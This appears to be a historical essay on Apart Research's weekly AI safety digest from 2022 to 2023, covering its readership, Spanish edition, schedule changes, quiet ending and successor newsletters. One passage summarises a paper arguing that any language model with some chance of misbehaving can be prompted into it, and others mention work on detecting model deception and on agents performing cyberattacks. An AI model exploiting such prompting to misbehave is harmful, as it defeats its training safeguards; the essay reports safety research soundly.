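There is even less evidence of how many people read the emails. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, shows what appear to be likes beside the most recent issues, with five for W14 and three for each of the last two. It shows subscriber numbers only to paying customers. Likes are a poor guide to readership, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #3* (2023) has only nine, and that newsletter has lasted more than three years.

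These figures don't include newcomers who heard about a course on the podcast and applied for it, which was the kind of result Apart most wanted. They also leave out conversations on Apart's Discord server, which Kran had listed in *Newsletter for Alignment Research* as a place to follow the field. Apart used its own short links for most of its notices, so it could have counted the clicks, but it never reported a count in an issue. The available evidence is consistent with a small audience, but is too limited to establish whether there were a hundred regular readers or a thousand.

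### The Spanish edition

In April 2023, Apart tried to widen that audience with a Spanish translation of the newsletter, which had its own Substack page. Apart announced the translation in W14, thanked Aitana and Alejandro for making it possible, and invited others to help.

Apart had by then been interested in Latin America for several months. In W49 it had urged the Spanish-speaking safety community to attend an effective altruism conference in Mexico City, and told them they could apply for help with the cost. In January it and Epoch, the forecasting group, held a small hackathon there on AI trends.

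A translation would have helped those readers, since much of the introductory material on AI safety was in English. But Apart wrote only two more issues in English after W14, and did not mention the Spanish edition in either. Unless the translators went back to older issues, they had at most three to translate.

### A reliable autumn and an irregular spring

Apart dated the digest's first fifteen scripts between 8 September and 16 December 2022, at intervals of six to eight days. During that period it renamed the digest three times, from the Safe AI Progress Report to the ML Safety Progress Update on 20 October, the ML Safety Update a week later, and the ML & AI Safety Update in November.

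The first sign of trouble is a short, undated notice that Apart filed between W47 and W48, so it probably comes from late November. Apart planned to tell viewers that it was pausing the videos but would continue the podcast and newsletter, and to ask for their opinions in a survey. The video descriptions for W46 and W47 still have placeholders instead of timestamps, so the team may already have been short of time.

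But W48 appeared on YouTube a week after W47, with timestamps, and Apart kept making videos until the end of March. It must have either changed its mind or paused for less than a week. It never reported any survey results in the later scripts.

The bigger changes came in 2023. Apart stopped dating its scripts that year, so some dates below are estimates based on the events and links in each issue.

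| Issue | Approximate date | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W50 | 16 December 2022 | Apart announced a two-week Christmas break |
| W07 | 17 February 2023 | It moved the digest to Mondays and took a week off for conferences |
| W08–09 | Early March | It covered two weeks in one issue |
| W10 | 15 March | It wrote the script on a Wednesday, after the release of GPT-4 |
| W11 | After 16 March | It collected notes but wrote no script |
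| W13 | 30 March to 2 April | It renamed the digest the AI Safety Digest |
| W14 | 8 to 13 April | It introduced a new design and the Spanish edition, and left YouTube |
| #27 | 16 to 21 April | It renamed the digest the Apart Newsletter |
| #28 | 24 April or soon after | None announced |

Apart returned from its Christmas break on 6 January, as promised. It then published six more issues in six weeks, but only three in the six weeks after W07. The longest gap, between W10 and W13, was about sixteen days, which is shorter than the labels suggest because W10 came out during the eleventh week of the year.

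The digest faltered in February and March but was roughly weekly again by April. Apart published W14, #27 and #28 within about two and a half weeks. The digest stopped after this recovery rather than gradually slowing down.

### Five changes in a month

The recovery coincided with an overhaul. In W13 Apart told readers to expect "a few changes during the next few weeks", and in W14 it introduced a new design. It had apparently moved the digest to Substack, which creates a "Coming soon" notice for new publications. Reletter's list of issues shows one immediately before W14.

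Apart also planned a farewell to its YouTube viewers, titled "We're leaving YouTube for a short while!" It planned to refer them to the newsletter and to AI Explained, another YouTube channel. The podcast seems to have ended at the same time. W13 is the last issue for which Apart saved podcast and video links, and the drafts of #27 and #28 contain only the newsletter text.

The name AI Safety Digest lasted for two issues. Apart switched from week labels to issue numbers at #27, counting from its first video. It had written six scripts before the launch issue, and #27 was the twenty-first issue from the launch onwards. Unlike week labels, issue numbers don't show when a week is missing.

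By this time Apart was also using the digest's mailing list for its other work. Between W14 and #27, it sent subscribers a report on the January interpretability hackathon, and in #27 it invited people to follow both the newsletter and its "hackathon updates" on the same site.

### The last issue

Apart opened #28 by saying it was back from EAGx Nordics, an effective altruism conference in Stockholm. The issue also links to a tweet by Stella Biderman, who led the work on the Pythia models. Twitter encodes the time of posting in each tweet's identification number, which dates this one to 24 April 2023. The issue therefore came out on or after that date, and the remark about Stockholm suggests that it was within a few days.

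It was almost certainly the last issue. It is the newest item in the manuscript, and Reletter also lists it as the latest, under the title "Large language models might always be slightly misaligned".

The title refers to a theoretical paper by Wolf, Wies and colleagues, who divided a language model's outputs into well-behaved and ill-behaved ones. They proved, within their framework, that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. Training the model to behave better makes the necessary prompt longer. This may make the model safer in practice, since an attacker may not be able to find or use a very long prompt, but training that only makes bad behaviour rare cannot guarantee that it will never happen. Apart explained both parts of the result in a few short paragraphs.

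It also covered an essay by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan on whether researchers should publish their interpretability work, which might help companies build more capable AI. They recommended deciding case by case, and taking more care with work that would speed up AI development much more than it would help alignment. The question was also relevant to the digest, which had publicised interpretability work since its first autumn.

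Nothing in the issue reads like a farewell. Apart told readers it was "ready for another week of notes" and ended by asking them to subscribe for news of its programmes, starting with a hackathon on 26 May. It left out the usual "see you next week", but it had also done that in #27.

### The missing announcement

Kran had promised in October to be "very public" about ending the series and to call for others to take over. He seems to have done neither. There is no closing notice in the manuscript, Reletter's list or the posts LessWrong lists for Apart, which continue until October 2025. Kran's own LessWrong posts after April 2023 cover hackathons, AI startups and tests of dangerous abilities, but not the digest. He may have told people privately or on Discord, though that would not have kept his promise.

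The kindest explanation is that Apart never decided to stop, but skipped one week, then another, with no particular day when an announcement was due. But newsletters usually end this way, and Kran had made the promise with that in mind. Reletter still lists Apart's newsletter as active and weekly, although it also lists the last issue as three years old.

Ending the digest without notice probably did little harm, because readers already knew where else to look. In #27, perhaps a week before the end, Apart had recommended two newsletters that were just starting, one from the Center for AI Safety and a fortnightly one on AI governance called Navigating AI Risks.

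### Possible reasons

Apart gave no reason for stopping, so any explanation is a guess from the timing.

Apart's hackathons may have disrupted the digest, but they are unlikely to be the immediate reason it stopped, because the next one was then a month away. Apart made W03 shorter because a hackathon was starting that day. During the digest's week off in February, which Apart attributed to conferences, it also published the results of its hackathon on overseeing AI. The issue it never finished in March would have been due around the time of its governance hackathon on March 24–26. However, Apart published W45, W50, W03 and W06 on the opening days of hackathons.

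The flood of AI news after GPT-4 is a weaker explanation. It disrupted W10, and by W14 Apart was complaining that there was too much to list. But Apart had already dropped the general AI news section from #27 and #28 and concentrated on safety research, which made both issues more manageable.

The arrival of new newsletters is the explanation that best fits the timing. The Center for AI Safety published the third issue of its newsletter on 25 April, within days of Apart's last. If Apart thought an organization with more staff was now doing the job, stopping would have been reasonable, but Apart could very easily have said so.

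The digest seems most likely to have ended for a more ordinary reason: a small team had other work that people liked more. For May 2023, the first month without a digest, LessWrong lists three research posts under Apart's name, with 119, 21 and 71 points. Each scored higher than every weekly issue on the list. Writing the digest took at least part of every week, and most of the linkposts drew no comments. Someone at Apart probably noticed the difference in response.

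### Later newsletters

Of the newcomers, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter lasted the longest. It began in April 2023 and was still coming out in 2026. It covers more policy and company news than Apart's digest did, and its third issue led with policy proposals, so it only partly replaces a digest of research.

The same organisation's older publication, the ML Safety Newsletter, remains closer to what Apart was doing. Kran listed it as monthly in 2022, and its sixth issue came out that October. Reletter's *ML Safety Newsletter* page now credits Dan Hendrycks and Alice Blair, lists 18 issues and describes the schedule as infrequent. Twelve issues have therefore come out in the more than three years since the sixth. Recent issues summarise papers, including work on using one type of language model to attack another, at much greater length than Apart could in a few minutes of video.

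Other research digests have appeared since, including The Guardrail and AI Safety Papers. A newcomer in 2026 has more summaries to choose from than one in 2022 did, but also far more research to keep up with.

### Apart and Kran after the digest

Apart kept running hackathons and built on them. LessWrong now describes it as an AI safety research lab that hosts the Apart Sprints, "large-scale international events for research experimentation". Apart worked with METR, a group that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous by acting on their own. In May 2024 it held a sprint on AI's risks to democracy, which received 23 entries, and in June it held one with Apollo Research on detecting deception by language models.

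Apart's research also became more ambitious. In November 2024, Jonathan Ng, Andrey Anurin, Connor Axiotes and Kran presented a benchmark of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. When Kran launched the digest, he had accused the usual safety channels of neglecting cybersecurity, among other subjects.

Kran remained Apart's director, according to his Apart Research biography, and joined the boards of Effective Altruism Denmark and the European Network for AI Safety. Apart had advertised the network's launch event in the digest's W13 issue.
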